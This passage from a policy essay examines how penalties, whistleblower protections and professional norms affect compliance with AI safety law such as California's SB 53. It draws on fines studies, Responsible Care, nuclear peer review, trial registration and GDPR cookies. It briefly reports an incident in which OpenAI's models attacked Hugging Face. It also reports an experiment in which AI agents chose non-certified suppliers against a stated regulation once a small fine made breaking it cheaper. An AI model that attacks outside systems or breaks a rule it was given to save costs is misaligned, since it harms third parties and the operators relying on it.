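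SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists, even if no one has been harmed. The Public Press's claim that the Act generally protects people only after harm has occurred therefore seems too pessimistic. The Institute for Law & AI points out that any employee can also report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore report that the company had lied about a catastrophic risk or broken its own framework.

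That engineer would have much less protection when reporting a danger that broke no law. Even a covered employee might hesitate, because the danger must be able to reach the Act's threshold for a catastrophe in a single incident. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk met this standard.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticised the Act for lacking a proper set of remedies. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, an amount that a developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than 11 minutes. But employees can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. The Act lets those who win recover their lawyers' fees, and it shifts the burden of proof towards the employer. These lawsuits are probably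 a stronger deterrent than the fine, although an employee has to be willing to sue.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

Employees of several companies can also act together. In February 2026, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to resist the Pentagon's demands over military uses of AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quoted the letter's claim that the government was trying to divide the companies, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The signers were trying to show that they shared a norm without waiting for a law to reveal it.

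A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A copy of the signatory list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), recorded 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026).

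The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. They did not ask any company to slow down at that time, though some reports described the statement as a call to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

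The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the statement was more than a protest by staff against their employers. It also required very little of the companies, because the signatories asked the government to act and did not commit any company to delaying a model. The statement is therefore good evidence of widespread concern about the pace of development, but weak evidence that a company would give up sales because of that concern.

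The statement may still have changed what employees believed about one another. An engineer who had worried about looking timid could now see that senior people at rival companies shared their concern. But almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, even though some of the industry's most powerful people had signed openly. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may have wanted privacy.

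Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that industry leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary. But experts told Axios that companies wanted the government to verify a slowdown and bind all of them to it at once, much like the conditions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set for a pause. If the experts are right, many people who support slowing down in principle do not expect their shared norm to be enough, and want regulation to back it up before their companies act on it.

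## When penalties strengthen norms and when they weaken them

A penalty can make a norm easier to follow. Someone who would support a slowdown only if rival companies slowed down too may be more willing to support one once those rivals face punishment for not slowing down. But a penalty can also weaken a norm if people come to see the fine as the price of ignoring it. Researchers call it crowding out when a penalty or payment weakens people's existing moral or social motives.

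### How penalties reassure companies that comply

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked officials at 233 American facilities what they knew about environmental penalties against other companies. They picked eight recent cases, such as that of a Louisiana chemical company that repeatedly failed to repair leaks, and interviewed people at facilities in the same industry and area. Only 42 percent recognised the case from their own industry. But 89 percent remembered at least one fine against another company, and 63 percent said their company had acted after hearing about a penalty elsewhere. The most common response was to review existing programmes, though 32 percent had installed new equipment.

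Fear of punishment doesn't explain these answers well. Officials who saw a high risk of detection and a fine were no more likely than others to report a response, and most of those who estimated the fine in their industry's case guessed far too low. Officials who could describe specific cases were more likely to report a response. Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of a penalty mainly reminded companies to check that they were still complying, and also reassured them that competitors who saved money by cheating would not get away with it.

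Thornton and colleagues quote Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 percent of people would comply with any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would comply as long as the authorities caught the 5 percent. In an industry of twenty companies, punishing the one that cheats could keep the other nineteen in compliance, while ignoring it could eventually leave only four complying. These figures were Bowles's impression, but they show how a penalty could support a norm among companies that never needed deterring themselves.

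A penalty reassures a law-abiding company only if it takes away the cheat's advantage. In the earlier example of a two-week delay, the larger developer saved $100 million by skipping a safety test. If California fined it $1 million, a competitor that had waited would learn that cheating is profitable even when the state punishes it.

The survey has other limits as evidence about AI. It relied on what officials said about their own companies, and some of those companies may have acted years earlier, when they were more afraid of punishment. American regulators had been enforcing environmental law seriously for more than 25 years, and Thornton and colleagues warned that their findings revealed little about younger regimes. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004), which drew on companion interviews, found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement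 mattered far more to managers than individual penalties did. SB 53 has no such history yet, so its first penalty could frighten developers more than it reminds or reassures them.

Another study gives fear a larger role. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* presented hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the Clean Water Act, the main American law on water pollution. The managers responded as strongly to larger fines as to more likely ones. Their company's past penalties and its attitude to environmental protection also affected their choices. The results may differ partly because the hypothetical choices stated the risk, whereas the officials in the telephone survey had only a vague idea of it.

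### Persuasion first, punishment later

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed an "enforcement pyramid". At the base, regulators deal with most violations by explaining the rules and persuading companies to put things right. If that fails, they issue warnings, then seek civil penalties, then criminal ones. At the top, they suspend or revoke a company's licence. Regulators move up only when a company refuses to cooperate, and move back down when it complies.

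This order is meant to preserve goodwill without relying on it. A company that made an honest mistake gets help instead of a prosecution, so it has less reason to resent the regulator. A company that cares only about money also has a reason to cooperate early. Suppose, using invented figures, that fixing a problem costs $2 million and that ignoring a warning carries a 30 percent chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $3 million, so it is cheaper for the company to fix the problem after the warning.

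The regulator in this example never has to impose the fine. An absence of fines can therefore mean either that the threat is working or that nobody believes it. Outsiders would need to know what companies did after private warnings to tell which, and California and the European Commission have published little about any such exchanges.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a full pyramid than SB 53 does. The AI Office can start by asking a company for information, then evaluate its model, fine it and eventually ask it to withdraw the model. SB 53's only formal sanction is a lawsuit for up to $1 million per violation. Officials can still talk to a company informally first, but a company that refuses to listen has little to fear from the lawsuit unless the attorney general can also use other laws, as he has against OpenAI.

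Some evidence suggests that the way regulators treat managers affects compliance. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* used hypothetical scenarios to test whether people in business are more likely to comply when they think the authorities are fair and legitimate. These views mattered only when managers dealt directly with regulators, which supports Braithwaite's case for persuasion in person. A law that mostly requires companies to publish documents and file reports gives regulators few opportunities to persuade managers in person.

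Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that persuasion can also go on too long, because governments have issued so many urgent but unenforced declarations on AI that each new one carries less weight. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and statements from Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Floridi accepts that non-binding rules can be useful when they lead to binding ones. He suggests checking whether a declaration gives named parties specific duties, requires monitoring, includes a review and sets a timetable for legislation. His argument is philosophical, and he does not measure how companies responded.

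SB 53 is a partial counterexample, since its author meant it to codify voluntary agreements such as the companies' Seoul commitments. Those commitments were more specific than the governments' own declarations, so the example also fits Floridi's view that specific duties are more likely to produce results.

### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) recorded how often parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

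| Average late pickups per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when it ended. A simple deterrence model predicts that the fine would reduce late pickups, because it made lateness more expensive.

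One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that parents had felt they should not take advantage of a teacher who stayed late out of kindness. The fine led parents to see her extra time as a service, and they bought as much of it as they wanted. Removing the fine did not restore the old feeling, so parents then saw the extra time as a free service.

The other explanation, which involves no norm, is that parents came late because the fine reduced the penalty they expected. The contract had never specified what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have worried that the centre would expel their child. When the centre introduced a small fine, they may have concluded that this was the worst it would do. Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell which explanation was right, so the experiment is weaker evidence for crowding out than its fame suggests.

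It was also small, and some later studies had different results. In survey experiments on a similar day-care fine, people said they would be late less often, and their answers returned to normal when the fine ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behavior, but a French town got a similar result with real fines.

In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) studied 32 after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. The town began fining late parents in January 2013, and late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Parents had helped design the scheme, and the town had justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by its financial cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude a child.

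Deschamps and Pénin credit these features for the improvement, but one town's before-and-after figures cannot show which of them mattered. Only about 0.6 percent of pickups were late before the fine, so the norm was already strong, and the French result shows that a fine does not always destroy a strong norm. The possibility of exclusion would also have stopped parents from concluding that a fine was the worst that could happen.

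### Could SB 53's fine become a price?

Like the fine in Haifa, SB 53's fine is small compared with what an offender can gain. Before the law, a developer that broke its own safety framework could not be sure what would follow. It might have expected a public scandal or a much harsher law. An executive could now read the Act and conclude that ignoring a promised test costs at most $1 million. If a safety manager asked for two more weeks, the executive could propose setting aside money for the fine instead.

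However, several differences make this less likely. Parents in Haifa knew they would pay if they were late, and the charge appeared quietly on their monthly bill. California's attorney general has to sue publicly and prove the company broke its word, which looks much more like an accusation than a bill. The Act also requires companies to follow their frameworks, so an employee can object that paying the fine would not make it legal to break them.

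The state's lawsuit against OpenAI under general law should also discourage developers from treating SB 53's $1 million cap as the most they can lose. If the court rejects the suit, developers will have more reason to see the cap as the real limit, and the fine will be more likely to act as a price.

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project is slight evidence that it does not see the fine as an ordinary expense, since a company that did might have been less interested in arguing about the wording of its framework. But OpenAI also had a reputation to protect and little to lose by denying a violation. Internal documents in which managers weighed the fine against the cost of a delay would be better evidence of how it sees the fine.

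Raising the cap on the fine would make breaking the rule and paying less worthwhile, but the size of a penalty can also influence what people think of one another. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that lawmakers should sometimes weaken incentives when a law also signals how willing people are to contribute to the public good. A very heavy penalty might suggest that few developers care about safety, which would weaken the norm. This is less of a concern for AI companies than for the general public, because developers have better ways to judge their rivals' attitudes than the size of a fine.

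### When a law goes far beyond the norm

Penalties also depend on norms, because officials often learn about violations from other people. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) defines a norm as the range of conduct people expect from one another. In its model, people do best when their partners behave much as they do. VoxEU's *social norms and enforcement laws* explains the theory more plainly, using tax evasion as an example. Some ways of avoiding value-added tax work only if both businesses in a transaction take part, so an honest business loses out if its partner cheats, which gives it a reason to report the partner. A business that also cheats is better matched with its partner and has a reason to stay silent, since a report could lead to an audit of its own accounts.

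Suppose the fine for breaking a law is $10 million. Each company has one partner, chosen at random, and a company that breaks the law pays the fine only if its partner is law-abiding and reports the violation.

| Share of companies that obey the law | Chance that an offender's partner reports it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | $8 million |
| 40% | 40% | $4 million |
| 20% | 20% | $2 million |

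When 80 percent of companies are willing to obey a moderate law, those that break it face a strong threat of punishment. If lawmakers replace it with a much stricter law that only 40 percent are willing to obey, reporting falls and the expected penalty halves, even though the fine is the same. Some of that 40 percent may then decide that breaking the law is worth the risk, which reduces reporting further.

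In the full model in the working-paper version, *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, larger fines and better public enforcement reduce the number of lawbreakers, but the remaining lawbreakers commit more serious violations because they adapt their behavior to that of other serious offenders. The model also implies that laws in strong conflict with prevailing norms can backfire, and that lawmakers may do better to tighten them gradually.

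California has roughly followed this advice, knowingly or not. SB 53 began with practices that the leading developers already accepted, and the governor's office has since recommended independent oversight and state standards. But gradual tightening works only if norms have time to change. If models become dangerous before then, lawmakers may have to choose between a rule that many developers resist and one that is too weak.

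The model probably applies better to employees than to rival developers, which rarely see one another's internal tests. In the earlier example, 20 employees knew about a skipped test and each had a 5 percent chance of reporting it, so the chance of at least one report was 64 percent. If most of them thought the test was pointless, and each had only a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the overall chance would fall to 18 percent. Mandatory outside audits would make a law less dependent on employees' opinions, since an auditor must look for violations whether or not the staff agree with the rule.

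### Penalties that people accept in advance

A mild penalty may work better if the people it binds have chosen it. Tyran and Feld found evidence of this in the common-fund experiment described earlier (*Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, 2006). Each player earned more by keeping the money, even after paying the penalty, but the group earned more if everybody contributed. Contributions rose substantially only when the players had voted for the penalty.

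The vote seems to have worked by changing what players expected of one another. People who saw that their group had accepted the penalty expected more cooperation, and people who expected cooperation tended to cooperate. But some of the difference may have arisen because groups that voted for a penalty had more cooperative members to begin with, and these groups might have contributed more even without one.

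This result offers some support for laws built on companies' own commitments. A developer that has written and signed a safety framework may feel more bound by it than by a standard the state imposes, and rivals may trust that developer more. But developers write their own frameworks and can later rewrite them, while the players in the experiment had no control over what counted as a contribution. A company could therefore agree to penalties and still promise very little.

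*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, compares compulsory and voluntary rules in a game-theoretic model of an AI race. Companies in the model compete to develop a technology first. Taking precautions slows a company down and adds costs, but skipping them risks a disaster that destroys its gains. Over time, companies copy the strategies of more successful competitors.

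A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Two companies compete for prizes worth $100 million in a given period and split them evenly if they are equally fast. A company that skips precautions is 1.5 times as fast, so it can win 1.5 times as much in the same period, but it has a 50 percent chance of losing everything. A careful company wins nothing against a faster rival. The table shows the first company's expected gain, excluding the direct cost of precautions.

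| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes precautions | $50 million | $0 |
| Company skips precautions | $75 million | $37.5 million |

Each company gains by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were careful. A compulsory penalty would have to exceed $37.5 million to make a company careful even when it expects its rival to skip precautions. An agreement could instead bind the companies only if both sign. Each would then expect the other to be careful, so a penalty above $25 million would be enough to remove the gain from cheating. Both should want to sign, because each would earn $50 million instead of $37.5 million.

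If the chance of disaster were only 10 percent, two companies that both skipped precautions would earn $67.5 million each, and a rule requiring precautions would leave them worse off. Under a voluntary scheme, they could decline to sign. Han and colleagues concluded that punishing all risk-taking can lead to bad outcomes. They found that voluntary commitments, with penalties for companies that break them, led to good outcomes in every short race they considered.

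This conclusion is too favourable to voluntary commitments if a disaster would also harm the public. The example includes only the companies' gains and losses, so a 10 percent chance of disaster looks like an acceptable business risk. Members of the public who might die have no say in whether the companies sign.

The model also depends on penalties proportionate to the stakes. The White House agreement of September 2026 was only "morally binding", while SB 53's penalty is very small and companies can rewrite the promises it covers. Neither gives a developer much protection against a rival that goes back on its commitments.

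### Threats compared with moral appeals

Tax authorities have compared threats with moral appeals by sending different letters to randomly chosen taxpayers. Some letters mention audits and penalties, while others appeal to fairness or say that most people pay. In *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, Antinyan and Asatryan combined about a thousand estimates from more than 40 such trials. Letters about audits and penalties increased compliance, while moral and social appeals were on average ineffective. The difference between the two types was modest, at 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points in the probability of compliance. Antinyan and Asatryan also warned that the benefit was probably short-lived and that selective reporting had somewhat inflated its estimated size.

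These trials are good evidence about what a regulator should put in a letter, but weaker evidence about norms. A tax office's appeal to fairness is different from a colleague's disapproval of cheating, and one letter may not change what people believe about others. The trials also did not compare a tax system with penalties to one without them. Frontier developers employ lawyers who already know the penalties, so they would mainly learn from a similar letter that the regulator was watching.

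An experiment from August 2026 seems to favour norms, but it tested AI models, not people. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models chose suppliers for an invented company. Suppliers with an environmental certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. On average, the models chose a certified supplier 69 percent of the time when a neutrally worded note mentioned a government regulation, and 94 percent when the instructions described pressure from local community groups. It is unclear whether the community message replaced the regulation, as a caption states, or accompanied it, as the description of the prompts implies. The neutral note also did not say that certification was compulsory. When the rule said that the state "requires" certified suppliers, average compliance was about 98 percent without any mention of a fine, so the experiment doesn't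 show that community pressure works better than a clear law. Adding a $2,400 fine that was unlikely to be imposed to the neutral note reduced compliance in nine of the twelve models. In Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, it fell from 60 to 8 percent. Some of the smaller declines may be due to chance, because each condition had at most 25 usable trials. A larger and more likely fine raised average compliance to about 92 percent. The pattern resembles the one in Haifa, but the models were instructed to watch costs, and the small fine made it easy to calculate that breaking the rule was cheaper. A company that uses AI agents for compliance work should take this result seriously, but it is not evidence of how the company's executives would respond to a weak fine.

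## Rules in other fields that changed professional norms, and rules that did not

Experiments on fines and appeals usually last weeks or months, while a professional norm may take years to form or fade. New rules in biology, medicine, the chemical industry and the web have been in place long enough to show what happened after the initial reaction. None of these fields closely resembles AI, but together they suggest when a rule lasts and what sustains it.

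### Recombinant DNA research

In July 1974, a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. The group worried that a bacterium with new genes might escape and spread disease. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

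About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected research, issued guidelines in June 1976. These were not regulations, and the main penalty for breaking them was losing NIH funding. Companies without NIH grants did not face that penalty, but they generally followed the guidelines too.

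Nobody measured compliance systematically, so the evidence is mostly an absence of known violations. That evidence is weak because outsiders could not see what happened inside laboratories. At least one lapse became public in 1977, when *Science* reported that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had worked on the insulin gene using a ring of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

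Funding helps explain why universities followed the guidelines, but not why scientists stopped work in 1974, two years before the guidelines existed. A norm explains the moratorium better. Leaders of the field asked for the pause and accepted it themselves, and it delayed everyone's work by only about seven months.

Private companies had more reason to fear legislation. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered several bills that would have extended the guidelines to private laboratories, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them binding on every laboratory in the city. Congress passed none of the bills, but a company that flouted the guidelines would have strengthened the case for them. It would also have risked losing a lawsuit if its organisms had made someone ill, because it would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care. Many company scientists had come from universities where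 following the guidelines was routine, so they may have brought the norm with them. It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered.

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from this history that scientists can regulate themselves. I think two facts limit the case's value as a precedent. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, so companies never had to follow the strictest version for long. The guidelines also did not cover everything companies did. OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* points out that the Asilomar rules were designed for academic research, and that standards for the industry's products came later.

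### Clinical trials

Researchers and drug companies have long been more likely to publish a trial if it favours the treatment. Registration makes an unfavourable trial harder to hide, because anyone can see that it took place. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains that from 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, as a condition of publication in its member journals. The penalty for not registering was a rejected paper, and an editor could check for a registration in minutes.

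Researchers responded quickly. Zarin and colleagues, who ran the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 that October, just after the journals' deadline.

In 2007 Congress required researchers to register many trials of drugs and medical devices and to post the results. Researchers must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of results within 12 months of collecting the main data, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day for continued violations. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could enforce these requirements only after a rule issued in 2016, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. The agency did not send its first formal notice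 of non-compliance until 2021.

Compliance with the duty to post results was poor. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015, Anderson and colleagues examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably covered by the law. Researchers had posted results within a year for 13 percent of them, and for 38 percent by September 2013. In *The Lancet* in 2020, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported an improvement. Of 4,209 trials with results due under the newer rule, 41 percent met the deadline and 64 percent had posted results at some point. The 2025 glioblastoma study still described underreporting as a problem.

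Trials that supported a drug's approval did much better. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined such trials for neuropsychiatric drugs. Of the trials from before the 2007 law applied, 64 percent were registered and 10 percent had posted results on the registry. All 41 later trials had done both. The registry did not accept results until 2008, which exaggerates the rise in posted results. But journal publication also seems to have become more honest. Of 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 were never published in a journal and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. All 6 later trials without a positive result were published, only one of them with a misleading interpretation.

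The best explanation is that researchers complied when someone they depended on could reject their work. Scientists need publications and drug companies need approvals, so journals and the FDA could withhold something valuable without proving a violation in court. This is deterrence, although the journals' rule also expressed the editors' view of good science. Journals had much less influence over the posting of results, because they could not reject a researcher who had already published or never intended to. DeVito and colleagues found that companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Companies depend more on the FDA, but they also have more staff to handle the paperwork.

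Even a result posted on a trial registry may be unreliable. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries with articles in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74 percent of the late-stage trials examined. An editor can easily confirm that a trial is on the registry, but checking every figure in the article against its entry takes much longer.

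### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt them.

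The codes called for companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI developers write their own safety frameworks. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* found that it had never done so.

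King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, but members did not improve faster than non-members. In some analyses members improved more slowly, though this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. The programme may therefore have had no effect, but there was no sign that it had helped.

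Dirtier companies were more likely to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. If they joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, the programme could look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and still found no reduction in pollution among members' plants. Some of their estimates showed an increase.

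The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 percent. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66, or about 15 percent of the same starting rate. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion destroys their own plant and injures their own workers, while their neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. If so, the programme worked best where it taught companies to do what was already in their interest.

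From 2005 the association required members to hire outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing environmental and safety risks, not whether it had reduced its emissions. A company could therefore pass through symbolic compliance.

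Responsible Care may still have achieved what its founders most wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. Outsiders seem to have become less likely to blame the whole industry, even though members were not cutting pollution any faster than their competitors.

### The nuclear industry's peer reviews

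American nuclear utilities also created a body to regulate themselves after a disaster, but theirs had much more power over its members. On the advice of a presidential panel, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced staff to inspect each plant. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, a nuclear consultant said that INPO's oversight "goes well beyond" that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

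A utility that ignores the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can face action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a member with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needed to share assessments this way, but every utility knew that it could. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

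Utilities had financial reasons to cooperate as well. Devanney, a blogger and scathing critic of the NRC, credits insurance. American law makes nuclear plants share the cost of a major accident at any one of them, and he says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The NRC attributes the industry's commitment to the recognition that one utility's actions affect all the others. These explanations are compatible, and in all of them utilities have a strong interest in one another's conduct.

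It is hard to tell how much safer INPO made the industry, because federal regulation also changed after Three Mile Island and nearly every utility joined at once, leaving no non-members for comparison. Its influence on newcomers is also uncertain. Several nuclear startups are now reluctant to join, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. They did not live through Three Mile Island and may not feel that they share a reputation with the older utilities.

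### Online tracking in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Websites commonly share visitor data with outside vendors that sell advertising or measure traffic, often through cookies, which are small files that identify a visitor's browser. Under the GDPR, most sites needed the visitor's consent to share this data.

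Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. By the end of 2018 the total had returned to its old level, though the number of advertising vendors was still 6 percent lower. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

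We would expect a sudden drop followed by a recovery if websites feared a new law and then noticed that nobody was enforcing it. It also points to deterrence that sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Suppose two sites each earn $1 billion a year, the first making $50 million of it in Europe and the second $900 million. Both face a maximum fine of $40 million, but the first has much less to gain by continuing to track Europeans. Concern for Europeans' privacy would not easily explain why sites with a small share of European visitors cut more.

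Most of the recovery came from vendors that were new to the site, since only a third of the links that sites had cut in the first week were back by the end of the year. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues estimate that a continuation of this trend would explain about a fifth of the recovery. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) found that the average number of trackers rose from 16.6 to 22.8 on sites subject to the law and from 9.3 to 19.4 on comparison sites. The law may therefore have slowed the growth of tracking without reversing it, but the comparison is rough because the two groups were so different to begin with.

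France later provided a better test of enforcement. Its data protection regulator, the CNIL, published new guidance on cookies in October 2020 and gave websites until the end of March 2021 to comply. It then sent 94 formal orders to organisations that had not complied, and fined some of the largest companies without sending an order first. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and it announced the fines in January 2022.

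*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived web pages to track how sites changed their banners. Across Europe, the share of cookie banners with a refuse button rose from 3 percent in 2018 to 31 percent in 2024. In France, compliance jumped in the months after the data protection regulator, the CNIL, issued fines, but not after it issued guidance or after its grace period ended. Some sites changed only after Google announced a new banner in April 2022, so they may have been copying Google as much as fearing the CNIL. The French sample contained only 81 sites with a banner throughout the period, and one of the study's authors works for the CNIL.

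Tracking before consent also fell in France. The CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) reports that the share of popular sites placing more than six third-party cookies before the visitor made a choice fell from 24 percent in January 2021 to 12 percent in August 2022. The grace period ended during that time, and the CNIL issued formal orders and fined Google and Facebook, so the figures cannot show which mattered most. The CNIL also had no comparison group.

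Fines were not necessary everywhere, so the French experience is not the only way to reach high compliance. Denmark had the highest share of banners with a refusal button in 2024, at 61 percent, although Dimova and colleagues list no fines there. Across 23 countries, compliance correlated more closely with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). Countries that care more about privacy may be more likely to publish guidance, so these correlations do not show that guidance works better than enforcement.

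Refusal buttons were still spreading more than two years after the French fines, longer than the first reaction to the GDPR lasted. But regulators were still bringing cases, so we cannot tell whether websites would keep the buttons without enforcement. Many sites do not seem to have accepted the rule's aim. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) found that most sites quickly follow a specific ruling on banner design, but that 6.3 percent of EU sites now make visitors choose between paying and accepting cookies, compared with 0.7 percent in an earlier study of a different sample. A site that had come to value its visitors' privacy would have little reason to impose that choice.

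### What made the difference

The cases differ in whether outsiders could see violations, whether the profession agreed with the rule, whether a gatekeeper could refuse people something they needed, and whether a regulator could step in if other pressures failed. The table lists clinical trial registration and results reporting separately because compliance with the two differed so much.

| Case | Visible violations | Agreement in the profession | Gatekeeper | Regulatory backstop | Outcome |
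|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Rarely | Broad | NIH, for the laboratories it funded | Threat of legislation | Few known violations |
| Trial registration | Yes | Strong among editors | Journals | Legal duty from 2007 | Rapid rise |
| Trial results | Yes | Weaker | Only for some trials | Rarely used | Many late or missing |
| Responsible Care | Only partly | Strong in public | None | Weak link to the codes | No clear effect on pollution |
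| Nuclear peer review | To inspectors | Strong | NRC, and perhaps insurers | Strong | Near-universal membership |
| Cookie refusal in France | Yes | Weak | None | Strong from 2021 | Large rise |

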